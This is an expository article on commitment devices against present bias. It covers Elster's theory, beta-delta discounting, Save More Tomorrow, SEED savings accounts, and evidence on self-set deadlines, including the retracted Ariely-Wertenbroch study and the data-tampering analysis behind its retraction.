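# Commitment devices against present bias: Save More Tomorrow, SEED accounts, self-imposed deadlines and stickK

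## Why would anyone restrict their own future choices?

A commitment device is an arrangement people choose now to restrict their own later options or make some of them less attractive. For example, a smoker might refuse to keep cigarettes in the house, or a saver might put money where they cannot reach it before December. Ordinary theories of choice have trouble explaining this behaviour, because in them an extra option is never harmful, since a person can always ignore it. The four standard examples are: Save More Tomorrow, a pension plan in which workers agree in advance to later rises in their contributions; SEED, a savings account in the Philippines that locks deposits away; a now-retracted 2002 study of students who set their own deadlines; and stickK, a website where people stake money on their own goals.

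### Ulysses and the conditions for binding oneself

The usual illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, and Ulysses wants to hear it and live. He has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears, so that they can row past while he listens. The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster built a theory on this scene in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses is not perfectly rational, or he wouldn't need the rope, but he is rational enough to know that he needs it. Elster described this predicament as "being weak and knowing it" (quoted in Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound*, 2025). He argued that such a person can achieve indirectly what a fully rational person would achieve directly, and he called the technique precommitment, or self-binding.

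Elster put five conditions on it, which Rothwell sets out:

1. The person carries out one decision now in order to make a second decision, later, more likely.
2. If the act changes the later options, it has to take something away. A new set of options that still contains all the old ones does not bind.
3. The act sets off some causal process in the outside world.
4. The first decision meets less resistance than the second would have met without it.
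5. Binding is something the person does, not something they omit to do.

The first condition rules out luck, because a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by mistake may go all day without smoking but has not bound herself. The third rules out mere resolutions, because someone who has broken many of them has good evidence that she will break the next. The fourth explains how a weak-willed person can bind herself at all. She acts before the temptation is strong, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast while the Sirens were still out of earshot.

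The third condition is the most disputed. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, argues that Elster insists on an outside cause only because he equates preferring something with choosing it, which leaves no room for choosing against one's current preference. Verbeek holds that a decision is already a commitment, so a person who has settled on a plan has reason to stick to it unless new information turns up. This seems right about what people ought to do, but it gives little help to those who have failed to do it before, who are the people most likely to want a commitment device. Verbeek says that people who expect not to act on their own decision should take causal measures.

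In 1979 Elster suggested that periodic elections might be an electorate's way of binding itself. By the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he called this a mistake, though he kept the core of the theory. Constitutions often bind people other than their makers, and a society usually has nothing outside itself to enforce the constraint. He thought an individual does have a part that can plan ahead and restrain the rest, whereas society has "neither an ego nor an id". The book's opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, says that people usually do better with more options but sometimes gain from having fewer.

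### Why people drop their own plans

As Elster acknowledged, the economist Strotz had reached the problem first. His article *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) opens with lines from the same scene of the *Odyssey*. Strotz imagined someone who plans their spending over the coming years and reviews the plan later, when nothing unexpected has happened. He showed that if the weight they give to a pleasure depends on how far off it is, they will generally not follow the plan, because the weights shift as the dates come closer. The only exception is discounting at a constant rate per period. The importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person still prefers the original plan.

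People with present bias keep revising their plans. Those who don't notice this become what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who do can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their future self, or they can settle for the best plan they will actually follow.

Strotz left the exact shape of discounting open. Later economists mostly settled on present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate costs and rewards over all later ones. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates this with a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 and eight hours of it on April 15. Asked on February 1, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On the morning of April 1, most people would be inclined to put the job off. This switch from the better option to a worse one that avoids immediate discomfort is a preference reversal. Ainslie, whose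 psychological experiments helped to found the field, adds that a switch counts as a preference reversal only if the person has learned nothing new about the value of either option.

Beta-delta discounting is the simplest model with this property. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed it in 1968. If $u_t$ is how good or bad period $t$ is for the person while it lasts, then in period $t$ they value the whole future as

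$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor per period, and $\beta$ is an extra factor applied to everything except the present. When $\beta = 1$, the model reduces to Strotz's constant rate, and the person sticks to their plans. When $\beta$ is below 1, the person is present-biased. If $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 1$, an hour of the unpleasant job counts as 1 when done now and 0.7 when done in any later period. In February, the job counts as 4.9 if done on April 1 and 5.6 if done on the later date, so the person plans to do it on April 1. When April 1 arrives, doing the job that day counts as 7 and waiting still counts as 5.6, so the person postpones it.

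Suppose the same person faces a single task that takes effort worth 8 on the day they do it and brings a benefit worth 10 later. The day before, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the task is worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = +1.4, and they plan to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full but the benefit is still discounted, so the task is worth 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1, and they drop the plan.

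The shortfall is 1, so an immediate penalty of anything above 1 for skipping the task is enough to make the person do it. If the penalty is 1.1, the person loses 1 by working and 1.1 by skipping, so they work and never incur the penalty. The day before, they would gladly have signed up for it, because without it they would skip the task and gain nothing, and with it they carry out a plan they value at 1.4. A fine that arrives weeks later would need to exceed about 1.43, because it is discounted by the same factor of 0.7 as the reward.

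### Knowing one's own weakness

All this assumes that the person foresees the reversal. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they know exactly how present-biased they will be, and naive if they expect their future selves to share today's preferences. In an example from the economist David Laibson (2018), a sophisticated smoker wishes she would quit next week but predicts that she won't, while a naive smoker is sure that he will, despite years of failing to. Only the sophisticated smoker has any use for a commitment device. Economists therefore treat demand for commitment as telling evidence of present bias and some awareness of it, because nobody with constant discounting would pay to lose an option, and neither would anyone who was fully naive.

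Most people are probably somewhere in between. Partially naive people know they are present-biased but underestimate how much, so the $\beta$ they think they have is between their true $\beta$ and 1. In the example, their choices depend on that belief. The true $\beta$ is 0.7 in every row below, and the last column uses it.

| Believed beta | Shortfall they expect | Penalty they sign for | What happens on the day | Value, seen from the day before |
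|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Does the task | +1.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Skips it and pays 0.6 | −0.42 |
| 0.85 | None | None | Skips it | 0 |

The person who believes in 0.85 expects the task to be worth 8.5 − 8 = +0.5 on the day, sees no need for a device, and fails without incurring a penalty. The person who believes in 0.75 is closer to the truth but ends up worse off. They sign up for a penalty of 0.6, which would be enough if their belief were right, but on the day they would rather lose 0.6 than the 1 they would lose by doing the task. So a little self-knowledge can do more harm than none, and people do sometimes sign real commitment contracts and then break them. High take-up, meaning that a large share of people accept a device when offered it, therefore does not show that the device suits them.

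In the simple model, people have no reason to choose a penalty of only 0.6, because a penalty of 5 would make them follow through and they would never have to pay it. In practice, falling ill, losing a job or having to collect a child from school can stop them from following through, and a larger penalty then costs them more.

### Hard and soft commitment, and the price of each

A commitment is hard if leaving it is impossible or costs money. It is soft if leaving is free and only inertia or a psychological deterrent, such as embarrassment, holds the person in place. Both of Strotz's forms of precommitment are hard if the penalty is in money. Elster counted telling one's friends about a plan to stop smoking as precommitment, although his conditions seem to admit only hard devices. According to Rothwell, he reasoned that telling them removes the option of smoking without sarcastic comments.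 Elster thought that physical prevention was usually impractical or too costly, and that everyday self-binding does better by changing the rewards and, over time, the person's desires.

The example can give a rough estimate of this loss. Suppose the person might wake up ill, and the task would then take an effort of 20 instead of 8, so that skipping it is plainly right. A device with no exit forces them to do it anyway. Valued from the day before, that is a loss of 0.7 × (20 − 10) = 7, against a gain of 1.4 if they stay well, so the device is worth having only if the chance of illness is below one in six. With a penalty of 1.1, they can stay in bed and pay, which reduces the loss to 0.77 and makes the device worth having up to a chance of about 65%. With a penalty of 5, the limit is about 29%. People who worry about bad luck therefore have good reason to keep penalties small, even though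 small penalties are the ones that don't work for partially naive people.

Even a soft device, which people are free to leave if they fall ill, can keep them in when they need to get out. Its hold still has to be worth more than 1 to the person on an ordinary day, and inertia doesn't disappear when circumstances change. Someone who stays in a savings plan because cancelling it means filling in a form may also stay in it through a month when they need the cash.

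Some arrangements are designed to block temptation while leaving room for foreseeable needs. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, modelled an asset whose owner has to start the sale one period before the money arrives. The owner can't use it for today's spending, even in an emergency, but can still draw on it for a bill due next month. In his model, new financial products that make every asset easy to spend may leave people worse off, because they remove a commitment that people were relying on.

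Another way is to hand the decision to somebody with judgement. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose discussion Rothwell examines, considers a drinker who gives a friend his car keys and tells the friend not to return them. Then an infant falls ill at a party where everyone else is drunk or has no licence. Unlike a lock, the friend can take the emergency into account, but the drinker has given up control over how the friend will weigh it. Rothwell replies that losing control is the purpose, and that a device which turns out badly in an emergency was still a commitment. That is a fair point about the concept, but it doesn't reduce the harm the device can do in an emergency.

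The law also limits how binding a commitment device can be. Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, pointed out that a guest at an American weight-loss resort could not legally bind the management to keep him there once he asked to leave. A vow to oneself has no legal force because the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. The guest can, however, agree that the resort earns no fee unless he stays. Hard commitments are usually similar contracts about money, made with another party who has their own reasons to hold the person to them.

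### Which self has authority?

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave an order on deck or the one now shouting a different order from the mast. Present bias makes the question awkward because the person who skips the task isn't confused and, on that day, considers skipping it better.

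Schelling developed the point with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab knows what is coming and begs them not to do it, but afterwards he bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, then changed his mind. Ahab's later acceptance proves little, because the Ahab who is glad to be alive is no longer the one being burned, and a spectator who approves is not in pain either. Schelling decided that he could not weigh the hour of agony against the life, any more than he could weigh one person's pain against another's survival, so backing the Ahab who wants to live meant taking sides.

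In a footnote, Schelling records Elster's proposal for deciding which of two conflicting selves is the authentic one. Elster's basis was that typically only one self plans and makes arrangements against the other, while the other, when in command, thinks only of the current episode. This fits Ulysses well, but it fits less well a story that Schelling (1980) told about his own boyhood. Wanting to toughen himself like a polar explorer, he went to bed with one blanket too few. He woke cold in the night, cursed the self who had removed the blanket, and resolved to put it back the next day. But at the next bedtime he was warm and removed it again, as he always did. Both selves made plans, and the warm one prevailed because he was in charge at bedtime, which is no evidence that he was right.

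Verbeek has a better reply, drawing partly on the philosopher Govert den Hartogh. The earlier self has authority over the later self, like a doctor's over a patient, where, and only where, the earlier self is better placed to judge. Someone who expects to decide in a hurry, with friends calling from the bar, has reason to distrust that later decision. Verbeek contrasts this with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting but foresees that in a few years he will not. Mark would be foolish to bind himself to avoid them, because what is good for him will change.

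Does the doctor's kind of authority extend to present bias? In the worked example, the person on the day knows nothing that they did not know the day before. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that comparing a person's welfare across such disagreements is problematic in principle, and they adopt what they call the long-run perspective, which is what the person would want, if fully informed, for their own future behaviour. By that standard the task is worth doing, because all the earlier selves want it done and the later ones, for whom the cost is over, are glad of the reward. Schelling's doubt remains, because none of those selves has to do the work, but it is much weaker for a tedious afternoon or a pension contribution than for a red-hot iron. The earlier self loses its claim when the later one has learned something new, such as that a parent is ill or the rent has gone up, but a device with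 no exit still binds the person then.

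## Do advance commitments to save raise saving?

Saving for retirement ought to suit commitment devices, because the cost comes out of this month's pay and the reward may be decades away. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes employees of whom 68% felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% followed through. Save More Tomorrow and SEED both try to help people act on such plans, but Save More Tomorrow lets them leave whenever they like, while SEED locks up their money.

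### Save More Tomorrow

The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow for American workplace pensions and published the first results in 2004, in an article named after the plan. It has four ingredients:

1. Workers decide well before their next pay rise. Neither the cost nor the reward is immediate, so present bias has little to act on.
2. Their contributions first go up when the pay rise arrives, so their take-home pay need not fall. This deals with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain.
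3. Contributions go up again with each later pay rise until they reach a preset maximum. Inertia usually keeps people at a low rate, but here it keeps them on a rising one.
4. Workers can leave at any time, which reassures those who are afraid of tying themselves down.

In the beta-delta model, with β at 0.7 and δ at 1, suppose that saving $100 of pay brings a worker benefits worth $120 in retirement. The worker would rather not save from today's pay, because the $100 counts in full and the benefits count as only $84. But a plan to save $100 of next year's pay looks worthwhile, because that $100 now counts as only $70. When next year comes, the worker would again rather have the money, by a margin of $16, and will stay in the plan only if cancelling feels like more than $16 worth of trouble.

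The first firm to try Save More Tomorrow had 315 eligible workers, and 286 of them met with a financial consultant. The consultant first recommended saving more straight away, and 79 agreed. The consultant then offered the plan to the other 207, and 162 of them (78%) joined. Four pay rises later, 80% of those who joined were still in the plan. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% of pay to 13.6% in 40 months, or about 2.5 percentage points per pay rise.

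Thaler and Benartzi did not assign workers to the plan at random, so nobody knows what the 162 workers who joined would have done without it. Some would probably have raised their contributions anyway, but it is hard to believe that the average contribution would have nearly quadrupled. The plan probably raised saving substantially among the people who joined it at this firm.

The 78% is a poor guide to what other employers can expect. It leaves out everyone who never saw the consultant or who took the first piece of advice, and the 162 who joined were about half of the eligible workforce. Much smaller shares joined at the next two companies, the steelmaker Ispat Inland and the electronics firm Philips. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler (2013) later put take-up at about 25% when workers have to sign up themselves.

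Joining is also weak evidence that people want to be bound. The plan is a soft commitment, so a worker who signs up loses no options. Someone fully naive about their present bias could join simply because the plan is a convenient way to save as they already expect to.

### When the employer signs everyone up

If only a quarter of workers volunteer, an employer can enrol everyone and let those who object opt out. Benartzi and Thaler (2013) argued for doing this with auto-escalation, the scheduled rises in contribution rates central to Save More Tomorrow. Many employers already enrolled new workers in the pension automatically, but about three-quarters of those plans started them at just 3% of income. Some workers who would have chosen a higher rate passively accepted the low one and could stay at it for years.

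When escalation is the default, it no longer counts as self-binding under Elster's fifth condition, because a worker who never reads the enrolment letter has done nothing. The employer is relying on that worker's inertia rather than foresight.

In early data, Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler found that about 85% of workers accepted the default. But most of the data ended in 2005 and the first increases were due in 2006, so they were mostly counting people who had not opted out yet. They acknowledged this, and noted that only 9% had opted out in the one plan where an increase had already happened.

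In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) observed whether workers escalated on the scheduled dates. In 21 American plans, 43% of the workers still at the firm escalated on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Some who did not escalate were already saving a lot. At one firm only 17% of workers escalated, but 43% of those below the plan's maximum rate did. Other evidence is more favourable to the default. At plans run by Vanguard, a large pension administrator, acceptance was 63%, 63% and 60% after one, two and three years. In Britain, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum default contribution rose from 2% to 8% of income, although by then opting out also meant giving up more of the employer's money.

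Choi and colleagues then studied the default's long-run effect on savings at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, default escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Because the new rules applied only to new hires, the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same pension balance, after withdrawals, by the end of the job. Adding default escalation to automatic enrolment raised this rate by 0.2% of income. Introducing both together raised it by 0.8%.

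Opt-outs explain a good part of the shortfall. For the two firms that added only escalation, the researchers projected forward from the first year and estimated gains of 2.4% and 1.7% of income, assuming 85% acceptance. Using the acceptance they observed lowered each estimate by 0.9 percentage points.

Catch-up by other workers also matters, because people hired before the change raised their contributions over time without any default. Choi and colleagues concluded that most of the workers who accepted escalation would have increased their saving at a similar pace without it. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a related pattern for automatic enrolment in more than 100 American plans and a British panel. The gains seen after 12 months were smaller after 36 months, and the average increase was modest.

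Job changes reduce saving further. Between 43% and 90% of the new hires at the nine firms left within five years. A worker who moves to another firm with escalation starts again at the initial contribution rate, and one who leaves early may also forfeit some of the employer's contributions. Workers who left cashed out 42% of their balances on average. Firms could pay out balances below $1,000 without asking the worker, and nearly all of that money left the pension system.

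Present bias can account for both the saving and the cashing out. Choi and colleagues describe a model that three of them built with Peter Maxted. In the model, present bias first makes workers stay with the default, then makes them spend the money once a job change gives them access to it. Workers who keep to a soft commitment through four pay rises may therefore still spend their savings when they resign. Even the money that stays in the accounts is not all new saving, since another study they cite estimated that extra unsecured debt offsets about 20% of the pension savings that automatic enrolment creates.

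The 0.2% figure is uncertain because it averages only two firms, and it was 0.7% before adjustment for differences in pay, age, sex and length of service. Choi and colleagues had put it at 0.3% in a version released four months earlier. It would be 0.9% if acceptance matched Vanguard's, on the generous assumption that none of the additional workers who escalated would otherwise have saved more. EconPapers' *Details about James Jinwoo Choi* still listed the study only as a working paper in July 2026. Even so, all these estimates are lower than earlier hopes. Benartzi and Thaler had assumed that escalation adds 3% of income for each worker who accepts it, which would average 1.8% at 60% acceptance.

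These findings are compatible with the result from the first firm, where the saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% among 162 volunteers. Those volunteers had heard a consultant's case for saving more and had chosen to do so later. Choi and colleagues measured the average effect on everyone covered by a default, which also includes people who think they save enough, need the cash or will soon leave the firm. A plan can therefore help most of the people who ask for it and still have very little effect on average across a whole workforce.

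Thaler and Benartzi both gave Choi and colleagues comments on the study, but neither seems to have published a reply. In an October 2024 op-ed, Benartzi argued for replacing the 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, with accounts that workers carry from job to job (covered in ThinkAdvisor's *Is It Time to End the 401(k)?*, 2024). Nevin Adams opposed the idea in *Et Tu, Shlomo* (2024), and thought one of Benartzi's main reasons for it was that contribution rates reset when people change jobs. If Adams is right about that reason, Benartzi shares at least one of the study's concerns.

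For plan years beginning on or after January 1, 2025, the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most American 401(k) plans established after December 29, 2022 to enrol eligible employees automatically and escalate their contributions unless they opt out. The nearest available estimate of the requirement's effect is the 0.8% of income at firms that introduced automatic enrolment and escalation together. The mandate doesn't remove the weakness at job changes, because workers who move still start at the new plan's initial contribution rate.

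### SEED, an account with a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested a much harder commitment. They designed the SEED account (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits) with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on Mindanao in the Philippines. A client chose either a month or a target amount, and could not withdraw anything until that month came or the balance reached the target. Of the 202 clients who opened an account, 140 chose a date and 62 an amount. Nearly half were saving for Christmas, a birthday or another celebration.

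Clients could not change the rule afterwards, but the bank would release the money for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they brought the paperwork. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. The account paid 4% interest a year, the same as an ordinary savings account, so clients who opened one gave up access to their money without compensation. Take-up of SEED is therefore much better evidence of a wish for commitment than enrolment in Save More Tomorrow.

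For a small fee, clients could also buy a locked money box to keep at home, and 167 of them did. The bank held the only key, so clients had to bring the box in to deposit the money. The box was easy to break open, so the barrier to spending the money was mostly psychological.

Clients did not have to make deposits. A lock on withdrawals can still encourage them to, because people have little reason to save today if they expect to spend the money next week, but it doesn't make today's deposit any less painful. A target amount gives clients a stronger reason to keep depositing, since those who stop can't withdraw their earlier deposits except in an emergency. Ashraf and colleagues also offered automatic transfers from clients' other accounts, which would have made the deposits for them, but only two of the 202 clients wanted this. Many said they didn't use those accounts regularly enough.

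The researchers randomly divided existing clients into three groups. Marketers visited clients in the commitment group at home or work, talked about the importance of saving, helped them set a goal and offered them SEED. The marketing group got the same visit and script up to the offer, but heard only about ordinary accounts. The control group got no visit. The main analysis covers the 1,777 clients who had completed a survey beforehand, with 842 in the commitment group, 466 in the marketing group and 469 in the control group. The marketers offered SEED to 710 people, and 28.4% accepted.

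The survey had tested for present bias by asking people to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same amounts in six and seven months. About 27.5% were less patient in the near choice than in the distant one, which is a preference reversal. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account than otherwise similar women. Among men the difference was 4.6 points and not statistically significant. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that Filipino women, who usually manage the household's money, are more aware of present bias and have more reason to counter it.

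The link is suggestive at best. Even among women, it was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. Similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who opened an account. Another 19.8% of people reversed in the opposite direction, more patient now than later, and the researchers attributed most of those answers to noise. The other reversals presumably contain noise too, although the researchers point out that this would tend to hide a real link.

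After twelve months, the offer had raised average balances at the bank by 411 pesos, about $8, from a starting level of about 503. This intention-to-treat effect averages over everyone in the commitment group, including those who turned SEED down. For those who opened an account, the researchers estimate a gain of about 1,715 pesos, roughly five days' income for a typical household in the study.

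| Effect of the SEED offer after 12 months | Against the control group | Against the marketing group |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in balance | +411 pesos (significant only at the 10% level) | +288 pesos (not significant) |
| Chance that the balance rose at all | +10.2 points (significant) | +5.6 points (significant) |
| Chance that it rose by more than 20% | +10.1 points (significant) | +6.4 points (significant) |

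The comparison with the marketing group matters most because it removes the effect of a home visit to talk about saving. In that comparison, SEED made people more likely to save something extra, but the average gain could be due to chance. A few large balances can change the average considerably in a sample like this. The effect on the median client, compared with the control group, was 62 pesos, a little over a dollar.

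Half of the SEED accounts still held only the 100-peso opening deposit a year later. Ashraf and colleagues offer partial naivety as one explanation: some clients realized that a commitment would help them, but not that this one would leave the hard part, making deposits, up to them. These clients lost little, since they had locked away only 100 pesos. Clients renewed all but one of the 110 date-locked accounts that matured during the year. These renewals could reflect satisfaction, though for accounts holding only 100 pesos they could equally reflect indifference.

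Balances in clients' other accounts at the Green Bank did not fall, so clients were not just moving money between accounts there. The researchers could not see whether people kept less cash at home or saved less elsewhere. They also call the effect on welfare ambiguous, because people may need the money they have locked away, and warn against using results from volunteers to predict what a compulsory pension would do.

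The gain doesn't seem to have lasted. In *Female Empowerment* (2010), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin found that the effect on bank savings was no longer statistically significant about two and a half years after the offer. They also found that the offer had given women more say in household decisions, especially women who had had little before. The account may have helped these women keep money from other people as well as resist spending it themselves.

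SEED also combined the lock, the box and an account with a named purpose. Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson (2013), in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, tested the lock separately from the box in an experiment with members of savings groups in Kenya. They gave some people a metal box and its key, to save for health products such as mosquito nets. Others got the same box, but a programme officer kept the key until they had reached their goal. A safe place for the money was enough to raise health savings by 66%. The lock added nothing on average, perhaps because people hesitated to put money where they couldn't reach it in an emergency. It did help those whose friends and relatives often asked them for money, and who could now truthfully say they had no key.

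## Do self-imposed deadlines improve work?

For more than twenty years, the standard evidence on this question was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), by the behavioural scientist Dan Ariely and the marketing scholar Klaus Wertenbroch. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, after a failed replication and an outside analysis that found signs of data tampering, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. Its results therefore no longer count as evidence about deadlines.

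Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people will set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, and that these deadlines improve their work somewhat, but that people don't set them as well as they could. People who set their own deadlines did better than people with only a final deadline, but worse than people who had to meet evenly spaced ones. This fitted the idea of partial naivety, since people seemed to know that they would procrastinate but not how to prevent it.

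### What the 2002 paper reported

Study 1 compared two sections of an executive course at MIT, with 99 professionals in total. Each student had to write three short papers, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, students chose their own deadlines at the start and could not change them. Setting all three deadlines on the last day of the course was safest, because students could still hand papers in early, but most students set at least one earlier deadline. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2001), a draft from before peer review, gives the average deadlines as about 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course. Grades averaged about 89 in the section with evenly spaced deadlines and 86 in the section where students chose their own.

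In Study 2, 60 people proofread three meaningless texts of about ten pages, each containing 100 deliberate errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. Twenty of them had a deadline every week, twenty set their own deadlines within a three-week period, and twenty had to submit everything at the end. The 2001 draft gave these averages:

| Deadlines | Errors found | Days late, in total | Earnings |
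|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 136.1 | 0.5 | $13.20 |
| Self-set | 103.5 | 6.5 | $3.80 |
| End only | 69.6 | 12 | −$5.00 |

In the published paper, the figure for errors found under the end-only deadline was 71.1.

### Deadlines that lowered completion

The first contrary result came from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and appeared in a journal in 2011. In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) offered 74 students $95 each to study for 75 hours over five weeks in a monitored library room. For 36 of them, that was the only requirement. The other 38 also had to complete at least 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the end of the second, and so on, and they lost the whole payment if they fell behind. Twenty-two (61%) of the students without weekly targets finished, compared with 15 (about 40%) of those with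 targets. If the targets had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the harm is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit.

Burger and colleagues then checked how many of the 36 students without targets would have met them anyway. Fourteen would have, or 39%, almost exactly the completion rate in the group with targets. The targets therefore don't seem to have made anyone work more steadily. They may mainly have disqualified people who would have fallen behind and then caught up. They may also have discouraged some students from starting, since nine of the 38 students with targets never logged any study time, compared with two of the 36 without.

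These deadlines were much harsher than those in the 2002 paper, and the students had no say in them. Bisin and Hyndman let some students set their own deadlines in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2014, published in a journal in 2020). Students had two weeks to alphabetize three long lists of character strings, and they earned $15 for each list they finished by its deadline and nothing for a late one. They completed 47% of the lists with only a final deadline, 41% with evenly spaced deadlines, and 37% when they could set their own. The difference between 47% and 37% was statistically significant. In a version with a single list, the completion rate was 57% for students who could set a deadline and 46% for those who couldn't, but that difference could be due to chance.

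The deadlines seem to have done harm by leaving students less time to finish. Students with deadlines started earlier than the others, but closer to when the work was due. The lists were also harder than students expected. Beforehand, they put their chances of finishing all three at between 83% and 90%. Those who started a list a few hours before it was due finished it less than half the time, while those who started at least a week ahead finished it at least 70% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because more capable or motivated students start earlier.

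Bisin and Hyndman also fitted the beta-delta model to the completion times. They estimated β at 0.23 with one list, which indicates severe present bias, and at 1 with three lists, which indicates none. They think having several similar tasks prompts people to plan, so the students who set deadlines for three lists were guarding against present bias that they didn't show in practice. The estimates depend heavily on the model. When they counted students' first attempts instead of their successes, the estimate for one list rose to about 0.6, so much of the apparent present bias may have been overconfidence about the task.

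### The replication

Unlike these two experiments, Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, copied Study 2 of the 2002 paper as closely as they could. *Psychological Science* published the result in July 2026. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Ariely had told them in 2014 that he no longer had the instructions, so they worked from the published description and produced the texts with the same online generator of postmodern nonsense. They randomly assigned 124 participants to evenly spaced, self-set or end-only deadlines over three weeks.

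Unlike in the original, participants worked on screen, and the researchers displayed the texts as slightly tilted images to make it harder to use a spelling checker or ChatGPT. They also doubled both the pay for each error found and the penalty for each day late. They added a $10 participation fee, held back half of it to cover penalties, and made sure that nobody could end up owing money. Under the original rules, many participants should have owed money, but when the researchers asked about this in 2014, Ariely recalled that the problem had never come up.

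The type of deadline made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or earnings. The groups differed on each measure by less than ordinary variation between people would usually produce. The changes to the design are unlikely to explain this, because they applied to all three groups. However, the limit on losses reduced the financial penalty for lateness for people who had done little work.

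Only about 50 of the 124 participants submitted all three texts, whereas the 2002 paper implied that everyone in its study had. A deadline may affect who finishes, so comparing only those who finish can mislead. Hyndman and Bisin therefore analysed the data both with and without the drop-outs, and found no effect in either analysis. People with evenly spaced deadlines submitted the largest share of their texts, 52%, but this too could be due to chance. The researchers had run a nearly identical experiment with 120 people in 2024, assigning deadline types by session instead of by individual, and the results were virtually the same.

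This is strong evidence against an effect nearly as large as the original, but weaker evidence against a small one. With about 40 people per group, a comparison between two groups would miss a true benefit of a third of a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time.

### The evidence of tampering

Hyndman asked Ariely for the original data in 2006, and Ariely sent him three files. In 2023 Hyndman shared them with Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who investigate suspect research on their blog, Data Colada. When the replicators asked in 2024 to publish a summary of their own analysis of the files, Ariely refused, arguing among other things that these might not be the actual data. The bloggers therefore first had to check whether the files contained the original data. The file for Study 2 reproduced all nine averages and all nine standard errors in the paper's main figure, though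 not all of its test statistics. The file for Study 1 reproduced every result of that study.

In Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, they describe four problems with Study 2:

1. The effect is implausibly large. The gap between 136.1 and 71.1 corrections is 2.5 standard deviations, while the gap in height between men and women is about 1.8. Nobody in the end-only group made more than 100 corrections, but 90% of the group with even deadlines did.
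2. Rows repeat. Of the 20 people in the end-only group, 18 had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts. The twins' ID numbers were always ten apart. The other two groups had no twins.
3. Expected correlations are missing. People who find many errors in one text should tend to find many in the next. In the replication, the correlations between texts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, but in the original file they ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. There was also almost no relation between how much people liked the task and how interesting they found it.
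4. The reported times are not round. People who estimate how long something took usually say 20 or 30 minutes, not 17 or 32. In the replication, 85% of the estimates were round numbers. In the original file 11.7% were, close to the 10% that chance would produce.

Innocent mistakes could explain some of these problems separately. Pasting the same block of rows twice would create twins but wouldn't stop people from rounding their estimates. Sorting each column separately would destroy the correlations, but it would leave round numbers round and wouldn't produce twins who match on all three texts. Uri and colleagues found no innocent explanation for all four problems and concluded that someone had severely tampered with the data or made them up.

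The evidence on Study 1 is more specific, because it can be checked against the 2001 draft. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, first worked out how the course was graded. In the section with even deadlines, every final grade is exactly the average of the five component marks, with participation counted as 100. In the section where students set their own deadlines, this holds for 36 of the 49 students. The other 13 grades differ from the average by whole numbers (−20, −10, −6, +4 or +10), which suggests that someone edited them by hand.

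Twelve of the 13 differences support the finding that students who chose to spread out their deadlines got better grades than those who didn't. All seven lowered grades belonged to students who had not spread out their deadlines, and five of the six raised grades belonged to students who had. The section's average stayed at 85.76. The finding disappears if the rule's grades replace these 13.

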